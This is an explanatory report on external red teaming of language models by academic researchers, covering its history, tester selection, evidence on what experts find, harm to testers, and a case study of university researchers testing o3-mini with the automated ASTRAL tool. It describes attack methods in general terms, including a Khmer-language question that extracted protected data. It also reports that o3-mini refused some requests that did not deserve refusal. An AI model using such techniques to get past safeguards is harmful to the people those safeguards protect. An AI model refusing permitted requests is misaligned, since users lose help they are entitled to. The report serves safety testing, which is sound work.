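# Red-teaming frontier language models with outside academic researchers

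## What external red teaming is and where academics come in

Red teaming means testing something by acting as its opponent. In artificial intelligence, it is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail, whether by getting it to produce harmful text or by finding behaviour its developers never intended. This report covers large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for a user. Companies that build the most capable models have their own red teams, and before a release they often ask outsiders to join in, many of them university researchers. External red teaming is adversarial testing of a model or its safeguards by people who do not work for the developer.

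"Adversarial" means that a red teamer deliberately looks for bad answers. A user who comes across one by chance is not red teaming, and neither is a lecturer who gives a model an old chemistry exam to see how it scores. "Do not work for the developer" means that external red teamers are not its employees, though it may pay them. A professor whom the developer pays by the project is still external.

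### From war games to language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. It finds the US military using the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The red team's job was to help planners find weaknesses in a plan before anyone else did by "thinking like the enemy", a phrase that *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) takes from the military tradition. Computer security borrowed the method, and its red teams simulate break-ins under agreed rules and then tell the system's owner how they got in.

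Language models fit this pattern imperfectly. A simulated break-in has an obvious test of success, but someone has to decide whether a language model's answer is harmful. Who gets to decide is one of the open questions in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public red-teaming events. Harm can also occur without an attacker. OpenAI told the US standards agency in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that its red teamers look for innocent requests that lead to harmful answers, among other things. A doctor who notices that a model invents medical citations is doing useful work of this kind without acting as an attacker.

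In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming should move back towards its origins. They define red teaming by its imitation of a realistic adversary, and say a real attacker does not care whether the weak point is the model or the software around it. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams that found little overlap between the two fields. The AI teams reported no planning or scanning stage before the attack, and none of the cyber teams had attacked an AI component. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues reject the view that AI differs so much from ordinary software that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing fast.

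The dispute matters for academics because it determines who counts as a red teamer. Sinha and colleagues would have a red team consult sociologists or virologists when a risk requires their expertise, whereas OpenAI lists sociology, anthropology and chemistry among the fields it recruits red teamers from.

### The vocabulary of a test

A developer saves a model many times while building it, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Outside testers may work on a different checkpoint from the one the public gets, so a flaw they find may be gone by launch, and a new one may have appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* compares two versions of one model: GPT-4-early, which followed instructions with minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which OpenAI had tuned further for helpfulness and harmlessness. Testing of GPT-4o, a later model that could listen and speak, ran in phases on successive checkpoints.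 In the fourth phase, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, 65 red teamers worked on the candidates for final release.

Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harmful use of a model: training it to refuse certain requests, the filters and monitors around it, and the rules under which a developer can close an account. They also make it harder to measure what the model can do. A biologist who asks an ordinary model for dangerous advice and is refused learns something about the refusal training, but little about what the model could explain if the refusal failed. To test this, developers make a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, harmful or not. Separately, testers can have different levels of access to a model's inner workings. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access includes some internals, and white-box access includes all internals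 and the freedom to alter them.

A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with a set scope, a chosen group of testers and a fixed period. The developer usually reports on it in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

### Neighbouring kinds of outside testing

Developers use outsiders for several other kinds of work that are easy to confuse with red teaming. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest attempt by a developer to distinguish them. It reserves the term red teaming for fine-grained stress-testing of safeguards, which also yields data for building later tests, and describes three other arrangements.

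Third-party evaluation, which OpenAI calls independent evaluation, is the practice closest to red teaming. An outside group uses its own methods to assess a particular capability of the model. For GPT-5, such groups examined long stretches of autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking, among other things. OpenAI gave the groups working on cybersecurity and biology versions with and without safeguards, and it let several others read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Evaluation differs from red teaming most clearly in what a negative finding means. A sound evaluation can show that a model is unable to do something, whereas a red teamer who finds nothing may not have tried the right approach. OpenAI conceded in its 2024 submission that red teaming alone does not establish how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would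 be.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's work instead of the model. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. A malicious actor might retrain it to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking, and testing this required large experiments that few groups outside the major laboratories could run. Reviewers therefore spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the rest.

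In expert probing, specialists give the model tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. A helpful-only model has no refusals to defeat, which fits OpenAI's decision to keep this work separate from red teaming. The two still overlap, because a specialist who invents a hostile scenario and pushes for the most dangerous help available is behaving much like a red teamer.

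Finally, an audit checks a developer or a product against requirements set by someone else. OpenAI has described red teaming by its network of outside experts as a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also distinguishes third-party assessment from auditing and from checks on regulatory compliance. The distinction matters in practice because people who mistake a red team for an audit may share less about their weaknesses, a warning that Feffer and colleagues repeat from the older security literature.

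Other organisations draw these lines differently, as OpenAI once did. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* applies the term to any structured probing for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". OpenAI adopted that wording in 2024, and it covers most of what the company later put into separate categories. According to the GPT-4 documents, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-4*, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, early access "as a part of our expert red teaming efforts" so that it could assess risks from power-seeking behaviour. Under the 2025 scheme, the same work would be an independent evaluation. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) uses the term "adversarial assessments" for tests that look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and failure modes. Because the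 labels vary, the task a developer gave outsiders is a better guide to what they did than the label.

### Why developers ask outsiders in

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four purposes for external red teaming. One is to discover new risks, especially in model behaviour that no reliable benchmark yet measures. Red teamers working on GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. Another purpose is to test safeguards. Testers of the DALL-E image generator found a class of requests that got past its safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened them before deployment. A third is to add expertise that a developer may lack. Scientists helped to judge how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments, and other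 campaigns have needed people who know a region's politics or law.

The remaining purpose is independent assessment. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This benefit depends on who chose the testers, who pays them and who can hold back their report. The voice imitation, by contrast, was a flaw no matter who noticed it, even a tester under contract to OpenAI.

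The harshest criticism of red teaming is mainly about its use to satisfy regulators. After reviewing six industry exercises and the research literature, Feffer and colleagues concluded that using it as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater", though they accept that it can be valuable when a company does it privately. Ahmad and colleagues also do not claim that red teaming is enough. They want it paired with externally set thresholds and with accountability for the risks it uncovers.

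### From DALL-E 2 to GPT-4

The early campaigns set the pattern for later ones, though the models they tested are far behind current ones. OpenAI dates its external red teaming from DALL-E 2, an image generator that it previewed in April 2022. For the earlier models GPT-3 and Codex, it had made only what Ahmad and colleagues call preliminary risk assessments. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL-E 2 that February. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. At first only about 400 people could use the system, including staff, board members and hand-picked academics and artists. By 18 May the company was ready to admit up to 1,000 more each week, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

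With GPT-3, scholars probed for bias while commercial customers were already using the model. When Vox asked an OpenAI researcher whether that made sense, she said that "maybe that should change for future models". With DALL-E 2, outsiders examined the system before customers used it, and their recommendations covered the release itself as well as the system's flaws.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training and about seven months before its launch in March 2023. It chose people for their earlier research or experience in fields including fairness, disinformation, chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, economics, law, education and healthcare. Over several rounds, they worked on early versions of the model and then on versions with safeguards still under development. The number of experts is uncertain, because OpenAI's system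 card gives more than 50 and the Frontier Model Forum's case study of the same exercise gives 41. The larger figure may include people who advised without testing.

OpenAI acknowledged that most members of this group had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many had advanced degrees or industry careers. It thought its way of finding people probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". In a footnote, it also conceded that the term "red team" could confuse readers and give false assurance. It said it was working towards clearer terms but kept the phrase for simplicity.

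### The roles academics take

In 2023 OpenAI called for applicants to a standing Red Teaming Network, so that it would no longer have to assemble a new group before each major launch. The network is the clearest example of experts being contracted individually, the role that most resembles consulting. The developer chooses people for their expertise and pays them for each project they join. OpenAI does not require experience with language models.

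Ahmad and colleagues include academic groups that study how well models withstand attacks, or what new capabilities models have, among external red teamers. An invited group brings its own research question and members who can challenge each other's ideas, and it usually wants to publish.

Other academics apply for access. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to propose work on unreleased models, with applications closing on 10 January 2025. Teams from two Spanish universities tested o3-mini under this programme. Whether successful applicants are red teamers depends on their project. OpenAI asked for, among other things, controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause significant harm. Building one involves testing the model adversarially, which is external red teaming on any sensible definition, whereas using the same access to build a general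 measure of research skill is third-party evaluation. OpenAI did state that the programme was "not a replacement for our formal safety testing or red teaming processes", but this is best read as meaning that the company would run its own campaigns whatever the applicants did.

A laboratory funded by a developer is doing red teaming only if it tests a model. Through its External Red Team Alliance, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that one of them, Tseng's at the University of Washington, received $25,000 for research in AI safety, security, alignment and other areas. An unrestricted gift carries no duty to test anything, so the gift itself is not red teaming, despite the scheme's name. If a laboratory later uses the money to attack a model,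 that test counts as red teaming, as it would have without the gift. If the model is Microsoft's, the testers are still external because they are not on its staff, but readers of their results would want to know about the money.

Uninvited testers have no arrangement with the developer. They open ordinary customer accounts, study the released product and publish what they find. The company may suspend their accounts for breaking its rules. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules, would remove that risk. Definitions differ on whether this work counts as external red teaming. In February 2024, OpenAI described external red teaming as work "in collaboration with a lab or company"; nine months later, Ahmad and colleagues wrote "sometimes in collaboration". The later wording is better because uninvited testers are also outsiders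 who attack a model to expose its flaws, even though they aren't part of an organised campaign.

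## Which academics are chosen and what they add

In an organised campaign, the developer chooses the testers, and its choices limit what the campaign can find. A team of chemists, for example, is unlikely to notice that a model repeats an insult in Thai.

### From open questions to a list of names

OpenAI examines the model before choosing people to test it. Staff ask what they do not yet know about the model. They also write threat models, which are structured guesses about what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause it. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these guesses are based on early tests that suggest new abilities, areas where content policy has caused trouble before, and how people are likely to use the product.

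The developer then chooses disciplines to fit its threat models. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it needed people who understood misleading pictures and biased depictions. A chemist might have to judge whether a model makes dangerous work faster, cheaper or possible with less training, while a lawyer or doctor might check for invented citations and misplaced confidence. The developer has less need for manual testing in fields that already have a trusted benchmark.

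Ahmad and colleagues also consider age, gender, education, location and languages spoken. By 2024, OpenAI had widened its search well beyond the mostly Western group that tested GPT-4. It reports in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that GPT-4o had more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Those totals don't show how many worked at universities, and they give little indication of how well each language was covered, since many probably had only one or two speakers.

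Staff usually make the first list of what to test, since they have seen the early results. Outside testers can then add to it or shorten it.

### Routes in

OpenAI's open call for its Red Teaming Network listed 26 fields, from physics and linguistics to child safety and steganography (hiding messages). OpenAI looked for proven expertise, fluency in more than one language, and no conflicts of interest, and it sought people from underrepresented backgrounds and regions. Joining did not guarantee work, and the company told applicants that even five hours in a year would be useful. It also promised to emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. The first round of applications closed on 1 December 2023.

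Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, combines its 18 gifts to university laboratories with a separate network of specialists who will test systems directly. The network is the closer counterpart to OpenAI's. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says Microsoft wants people who know particular kinds of attack, languages, cultures or technical fields that its own teams may not fully cover. It describes the gifts as support for researchers already working on difficult, unresolved questions. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, the same as Tseng's laboratory.

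Published exercises by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta show other ways of assembling a team. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues describe how Anthropic used crowdworkers to attack an early Claude model and later worked on national security risks with Claude 2. DeepMind used language models to attack Gopher, one of its early models. For a larger exercise in January 2024, Google DeepMind recruited 313 people, aiming for an even spread of gender and ethnicity, and had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge answers in their own fields. Meta has published the instructions from a 2021 exercise, including its categories of harm and a definition of each. These records cover only particular exercises, so they are a poor guide to which academics the three companies invite now.

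### What academics know

The case for inviting academics rests on the premises that they know things a developer's staff do not, that this knowledge reveals failures the staff would miss, and that those failures matter.

The first premise is easy to defend for languages and local customs. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, to test four models for cultural bias. Before the test, the experts named the kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* groups their answers under nine shared headings, but the experts from India also named caste, and those from South Korea also named physical appearance. A developer could hire a sociologist from India, but it could not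 keep one on staff from every society where people use its product.

The premise is less secure for technical fields, because a large company can employ its own biologists and lawyers. However, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who red-team language models, and none had collaborated with experts outside computer science specifically for red teaming, though some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects. This suggests a gap, and not only at companies, since at least one of the 22 had an academic supervisor. A university computer scientist may know much the same things as the developer's own computer scientists. The premise therefore supports inviting people for particular knowledge, which a university post only roughly indicates.

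### Whether they find what others miss

In a fair test of the second premise, academics, company staff and lay people would get the same model, instructions and time, and judges would assess the results without knowing who produced them. Each available study meets only some of these conditions.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that mixed clinicians with technologists. Its 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. They had about two hours to put realistic clinical requests to a choice of four models, and they reported 32 requests that produced potentially harmful answers. In one, a model recommended a knee replacement for a 79-year-old whose symptoms pointed to a nerve problem or an inflamed bursa, a mistake that takes medical training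 to recognise. In another, a model praised the improvement between two spinal X-rays that were actually the same image. Anyone could have seen this error, but knowing what a surgeon might ask probably helped in writing the request.

Balazadeh and colleagues argue that developers without clinical expertise might not recognise such failures. This is plausible. The workshop shows that clinicians can find these failures, but no group without clinicians attempted the same task, so it is unclear whether others would have missed them.

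Google DeepMind's January 2024 exercise compared members of targeted groups with outsiders. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people attack a model in 8,360 conversations. When the aim was to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, they assigned half the attacks to members of that group and half to outsiders. Members were not significantly more successful. But in conversations aimed at hate speech, raters from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. Personal background seems to have affected what people recognised as harmful more than their ability to provoke it. These testers drew on their own lives, though, and years of academic study might help in other ways.

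In the Singapore exercise, the 54 experts produced 1,335 successful exploits in half a day. In a separate online phase, according to Campaign Asia, more than 300 participants from seven countries made 3,104 submissions, and the organisers confirmed 1,887 of them. The experts found far more per person, but they also worked face to face and had helped to define the biases in advance, so their expertise is only one possible explanation.

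Knowledge of a language has clearer effects. Of the experts' successes, 69.4% were in regional languages, although IMDA cautions that the testers' own fluency influenced this figure. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later event, at which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but got the data from the same app immediately by asking a simple question in Khmer. In this single case, the skill that mattered was speaking Khmer, which doesn't require academic training.

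Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review found that crowds with limited time tended to stick to risks where attacks were easy, while subject specialists explored other risks in more detail. But the specialists had fewer limits on time and computing power, and a crowd with the same resources might have gone deeper too. Individual talent also complicates the comparison, because one or two gifted people in a team of 20 could decide the result whatever their profession. In Anthropic's exercise with crowdworkers, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 15% of the testers made about 80% of nearly 39,000 attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others.

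The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a red team's composition among the factors that can significantly change what it finds. The studies above support this, but none of them compares academics with a developer's own staff. In specialised fields, academics probably find problems that staff miss, but this is untested.

### People and automated tools

Instead of relying on outside experts, developers can use their own staff or, now, software that generates and sends attacks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Most of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal or do something it was supposed to refuse. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But on some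 creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

Users chose their own methods, and those who could write attack software may also have been more skilled or more persistent. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, the security firm that runs the platform. A more important limit on using these results to argue for academics is that a computer could verify every success, which it cannot do as easily for a judgment such as whether a patient needs a new knee.

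According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural inputs that automated attacks discover, but they have also devised strategies that automated systems do not find on their own. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) thought experts from many fields would have to supply the first examples and principles for automated tools, especially in areas with no existing data. That is one person's opinion, but it suggests a sensible division of labour in which specialists decide what to look for and what counts as harm, and software does most of the searching.

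### Whether the failures matter

A failure can matter because it happens often or because it would do great damage. Red teaming provides weak evidence about frequency. In Singapore, the experts posed as ordinary users, and 86.1% of their successful exploits took only one prompt, which suggests that the public could come across the same biases by accident. But the percentage is partly a result of the scoring, which the organisers designed to encourage single prompts because those are easier to turn into benchmarks.

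The healthcare workshop recorded only failures, so an error rate cannot be calculated. When the organisers reran all the prompts two to four months later, many failures did not recur, sometimes even on the model that first produced them. An expert can find a real fault that disappears after an update or appears only some of the time.

Red teaming may also miss failures that ordinary users encounter. Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of sampled conversations from their own red-teaming exercise with those of sampled conversations that ordinary users had flagged as unsatisfactory. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations but only 52 of the 3,976 from the exercise, in which red teamers had concentrated on race, gender and medical topics as instructed. The researchers concluded that red teaming needs more work to cover failures in real use.

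Users report only the failures they notice and object to. A patient who receives bad surgical advice may be satisfied with it, and someone who gets useful help with a weapon has no reason to complain. Specialists are most valuable for finding serious harms that users can't or won't report. A developer would learn more about everyday irritations from user complaints than from specialists.

### Who sets the questions

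Good testers are less useful if their instructions direct them away from the worst problems. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Some instructions asked people to make the model behave badly, while others named one risk and divided it into subcategories. The paper also reports simulations that varied only the instructions. AI agents given 45 sets of instructions made 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming either a broad area of risk or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than an intermediate level of detail. Giving examples of harm was associated with more successes, and giving definitions with fewer.

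From this, they argue that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". The agents were not people, and a professor can question a poor instruction or look beyond it, so the effects may differ in size in a real campaign. Even so, a developer that asks only about chemistry is unlikely to learn much about elections.

OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, but this does not guarantee breadth. Weidinger and colleagues compared their own tightly specified exercise with two that were more open, one run by Anthropic and one held at the hacker convention DEF CON. Testers in the open exercises clustered around topics such as malicious use and personal data, which the organisers had not singled out as main targets. Detailed instructions spread attacks fairly evenly across the chosen demographic groups, but Weidinger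 and colleagues accept that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise. A campaign could reasonably assign some topics and leave time for testers to follow their own suspicions. Publishing the instructions, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, would at least let readers see which areas testers were not asked to examine.

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that participants in public events can evaluate only a system that already exists and have no say in what a company builds. Academics invited shortly before a launch are in much the same position. They can influence safeguards and perhaps the release, but the company has already made the main decisions about the model, and more open instructions would not change that.

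### Head starts and rising expertise

Testers who see a model early can plan experiments around it, abandon work it will make obsolete, and strengthen their ties with the developer. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say it could give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. They want it addressed but propose no specific remedy.

The Red Teaming Network's rule against conflicts of interest helps only a little, because the person who knows most about a risk has often built a research career on it. Confidentiality can delay a tester's paper, but the tester still knows what the model could do. Inviting different people to each campaign would spread this advantage among more researchers, but it would also mean losing experienced testers.

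Personal ties raise a related concern. Pistorius notes that Tseng was a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research before she came to Washington, and that she helped with Microsoft's work on AI safety while she was there. This is not evidence of favouritism, and such experience may make a researcher better qualified, but it shows why clear selection criteria are useful in a field where researchers move between universities and companies. "Already investigating difficult questions" is not a clear criterion, because it also describes a great many laboratories that did not receive a gift.

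As models improve, fewer people are qualified to judge them. A student can see that a model has written an insult, but it may take a practising virologist to tell whether a laboratory plan would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need increasing knowledge, and increasing effort to get past safeguards. This favours specialists over lay testers, at least while the specialists can still follow the model's work. But in a narrow field, the few people who could assess an answer may already be advising a competitor or have only a few hours a year to spare. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using automated methods to reserve human time for the areas where it is most valuable.

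### Harm to testers

Red teamers may spend hours reading abuse or imagining how to hurt people, and those who know a harm from experience may find this hardest. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of work affected 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that faces widespread prejudice about its abilities. Participants spent up to 45 minutes trying to make commercial chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. They rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

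In questionnaires, participants reported much stronger distress and negative feelings after the task than before it, with effect sizes of around one standard deviation. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a sense that their future might not turn out well. Many participants still valued the work. Fourteen wanted more time, and in interviews participants said that helping to protect others gave them a sense of agency.

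The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of red teaming from that of reading the same insults in another setting. Its precautions may also have reduced the harm. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of vulnerability to trauma, warned everyone about the content beforehand, and let participants stop at any time with full pay. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task, participants had a break with guided breathing, a debriefing and an offer of free counselling. No participant reported lasting distress.

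Academics who test models on extremism or child abuse will need similar protection, even if they know the subject professionally. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. The Google DeepMind exercise included rest and let people opt out of tasks. It also found that members of targeted groups were no better than outsiders at provoking hate speech about their own group. This suggests a way to ask less of them: other testers could write the attacks, and members of the group could judge a smaller selection of the answers.

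## How a test runs: two Spanish universities and o3-mini

Once a developer has chosen its testers, it sets the scope of the campaign, picks a version of the model, writes instructions and provides an interface. The testers attack the model and document what happens, and the developer then interprets the results. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI handles these steps. In January 2025, researchers at the universities of Mondragon and Seville carried out most of these steps with a beta version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and published enough figures for others to check their conclusions.

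### Scope, version and instructions

The scope sets out which risks the red-teaming covers. Each risk should be specific enough to test, such as whether the model would help a political campaign decide which voters to target, rather than a broad topic like "politics".

The right version of a model to test depends on the purpose of the test. Testers who get a model before it has safeguards can learn what it can do, and the developer has time to respond, but early checkpoints sometimes give poor or untypical answers. Testers who get a later version can attack its safeguards and look for remaining risks.

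Instructions typically describe the model, its known limits and its existing safeguards. They also explain how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to record results. They can be open-ended or structured.

Open-ended instructions let testers explore freely, which helps them find new risks but makes the results harder to process. If one tester works on elections and another on chemistry, each using their own method, the developer will struggle to count or compare what they found. Structured instructions specify the subjects, the threat models and the format for findings. When ten testers try the same 20 scenarios, the developer can tally the results and repeat the exercise on the next version.

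### Three kinds of interface

A programming interface, or API, lets testers' own software send prompts to the model and collect its answers. It makes tests with thousands of prompts practical, but someone has to write the software, and the answers may differ from those in the finished app. A product interface is the app itself or a preview of it. Anyone can use it, and it shows testers roughly what customers will see, but typing prompts by hand is slow.

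OpenAI did its own red teaming of o3-mini with a tool that displays several answers to the same prompt side by side, as described in the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025). Red teamers entered prompts they expected to cause trouble and saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and a near-final checkpoint of o3-mini, without knowing which was which. They rated the answers for safety, as did other red teamers and an outside data-labelling company. O3-mini's estimated win rate against GPT-4o was 73% when the prompt's writer rated the answers and 82% to 83% when others did. O3-mini and o1 were about even.

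OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe, so the test can show which model does better on difficult prompts but not how often any model fails. O3-mini refused 56% of the requests, compared with 34% for GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that not all of these requests deserved a refusal, so some of o3-mini's lead may come from excessive caution.

### Making sense of the results

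Testers usually record each prompt and answer, along with the type of risk, its severity and their reasons for the rating. Staff then check whether a company policy covers the example and whether the answer broke it. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or change what they want the model to do. Testers and staff can disagree, since a tester may object to an answer that the company's rules allow.

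Some findings become automated tests that can be rerun cheaply. Open-ended red teaming of DALL-E 3 showed, among other weaknesses, that it could produce images likely to mislead people. For some of these weaknesses, OpenAI took the red teamers' prompts, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used the larger set to check whether the system refused such requests or reworded them safely.

### Early access to o3-mini

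OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini on 20 December 2024 and, as Fortune (2024) reported, at first offered them only to safety researchers who applied through its early-access programme. OpenAI encouraged applicants who wanted to demonstrate harms to focus on ones that widely used models could not already cause.

The Spanish team, whose joint project is called Trust4AI, proposed a more routine test. It used its access to run its existing tool, ASTRAL, on o3-mini. ASTRAL tests how models respond to unsafe requests on familiar subjects such as drugs and hate speech. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "red teaming" for work with prompts written by people. Software wrote this study's prompts, but the study still fits the broader definition of external red teaming.

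o3-mini has long been superseded. Epoch AI's *o3-mini* page ranks it first among the 91 models tracked at its release, but joint 124th among the 248 tracked since. The test is now useful for its method, including the parts that went wrong.

### How ASTRAL writes, sends and grades prompts

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) set out to fix two faults in ready-made collections of test prompts. Developers can train new models on published prompts, which makes those prompts useless as a test, and the collections go out of date. One collection mentioned fentanyl only once in 839 entries about drugs.

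ASTRAL crosses 14 safety categories with six writing styles (such as slang) and five persuasion techniques (such as quoting statistics), giving 420 combinations. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, writes the same number of prompts for each combination, so every category is covered equally. The model works from examples, including 20 prompts per category that had already produced unsafe answers, and it can search the news for current events.

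Some of the resulting prompts are harmless. One published example asks how communities could prevent cruelty to animals, and a helpful answer would also be safe.

ASTRAL then sends each prompt to the model being tested and stores the answer. It doesn't continue the conversation, so it can't find failures that appear only after several exchanges.

GPT-3.5 also grades the answers. It labels each one safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason. A refusal counts as safe. The grader receives the answer without the prompt and is instructed not to judge whether the information is correct.

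To choose a grader, Ugarte and colleagues tested eight models on 706 GPT-3.5 answers that people had already labelled, half of them safe and half unsafe. GPT-3.5 classified 93% of the answers correctly, compared with 86% for the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 marked about 9% of the unsafe answers as safe, while Llama Guard, a model designed for this task, marked 64% of them as safe.

### Where the 10,080 prompts came from

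In November 2024, the team had written prompts with three versions of ASTRAL. The basic version had examples for each safety category, another also had examples of the writing styles and persuasion techniques, and the full version could search the news as well. Each wrote three prompts per combination:

420 × 3 = 1,260 prompts per version, and 1,260 × 3 = 3,780 in all.

For o3-mini, the team added a new set in January 2025, when the news included Donald Trump's inauguration and a ceasefire in Gaza. This time it used only the full version and asked for 15 prompts per combination:

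420 × 15 = 6,300, and 3,780 + 6,300 = 10,080.

That makes 720 prompts in each safety category.

When the team began sending test prompts, many produced a policy violation error. Arrieta and colleagues think a filter in OpenAI's API blocked these prompts before they reached the model. The researchers couldn't control the filter, so they changed ASTRAL to count every blocked prompt as safe.

### The 87 unsafe answers

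GPT-3.5 labelled 122 answers unsafe and 29 unknown. The researchers read all 151 and confirmed that 87 were unsafe, 79 from the unsafe group and eight from the unknown group. About a third of GPT-3.5's "unsafe" labels were false alarms.

| Safety category | November prompts | January prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics, politics | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Animal abuse | 10 | 4 | 14 |
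| Terrorism, organised crime | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Sexually explicit content | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Child abuse | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Financial and property crime | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discrimination, stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation on ethics, law and safety | 0 | 1 | 1 |
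| Violence, incitement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All categories** | **32** | **55** | **87** |

These results are not a reliable ranking of the model's weaknesses. Arrieta and colleagues do not break down the blocked prompts by category, so the zero for self-harm could mean that o3-mini handled the subject well or that the filter stopped most of the prompts. The single case of misinformation is even less informative, because the grader had instructions to ignore accuracy.

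Most of the unsafe political answers came from the January prompts. The full version of ASTRAL produced 29 from 450 prompts in January (6.4%), compared with two from 90 in November (2.2%). Arrieta and colleagues suggest that the increase may be due to the many January prompts about Trump's pardons for people involved in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A model could plausibly handle events less well when they are too recent for its training, but two answers in November are too few for a reliable comparison.

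### Two failure rates

The simplest failure rate divides the unsafe answers by all the prompts:

87 ÷ 10,080 = 0.86%.

The filter, however, had blocked 4,491 prompts, or 45% of the total. Leaving those out gives a rate almost twice as high:

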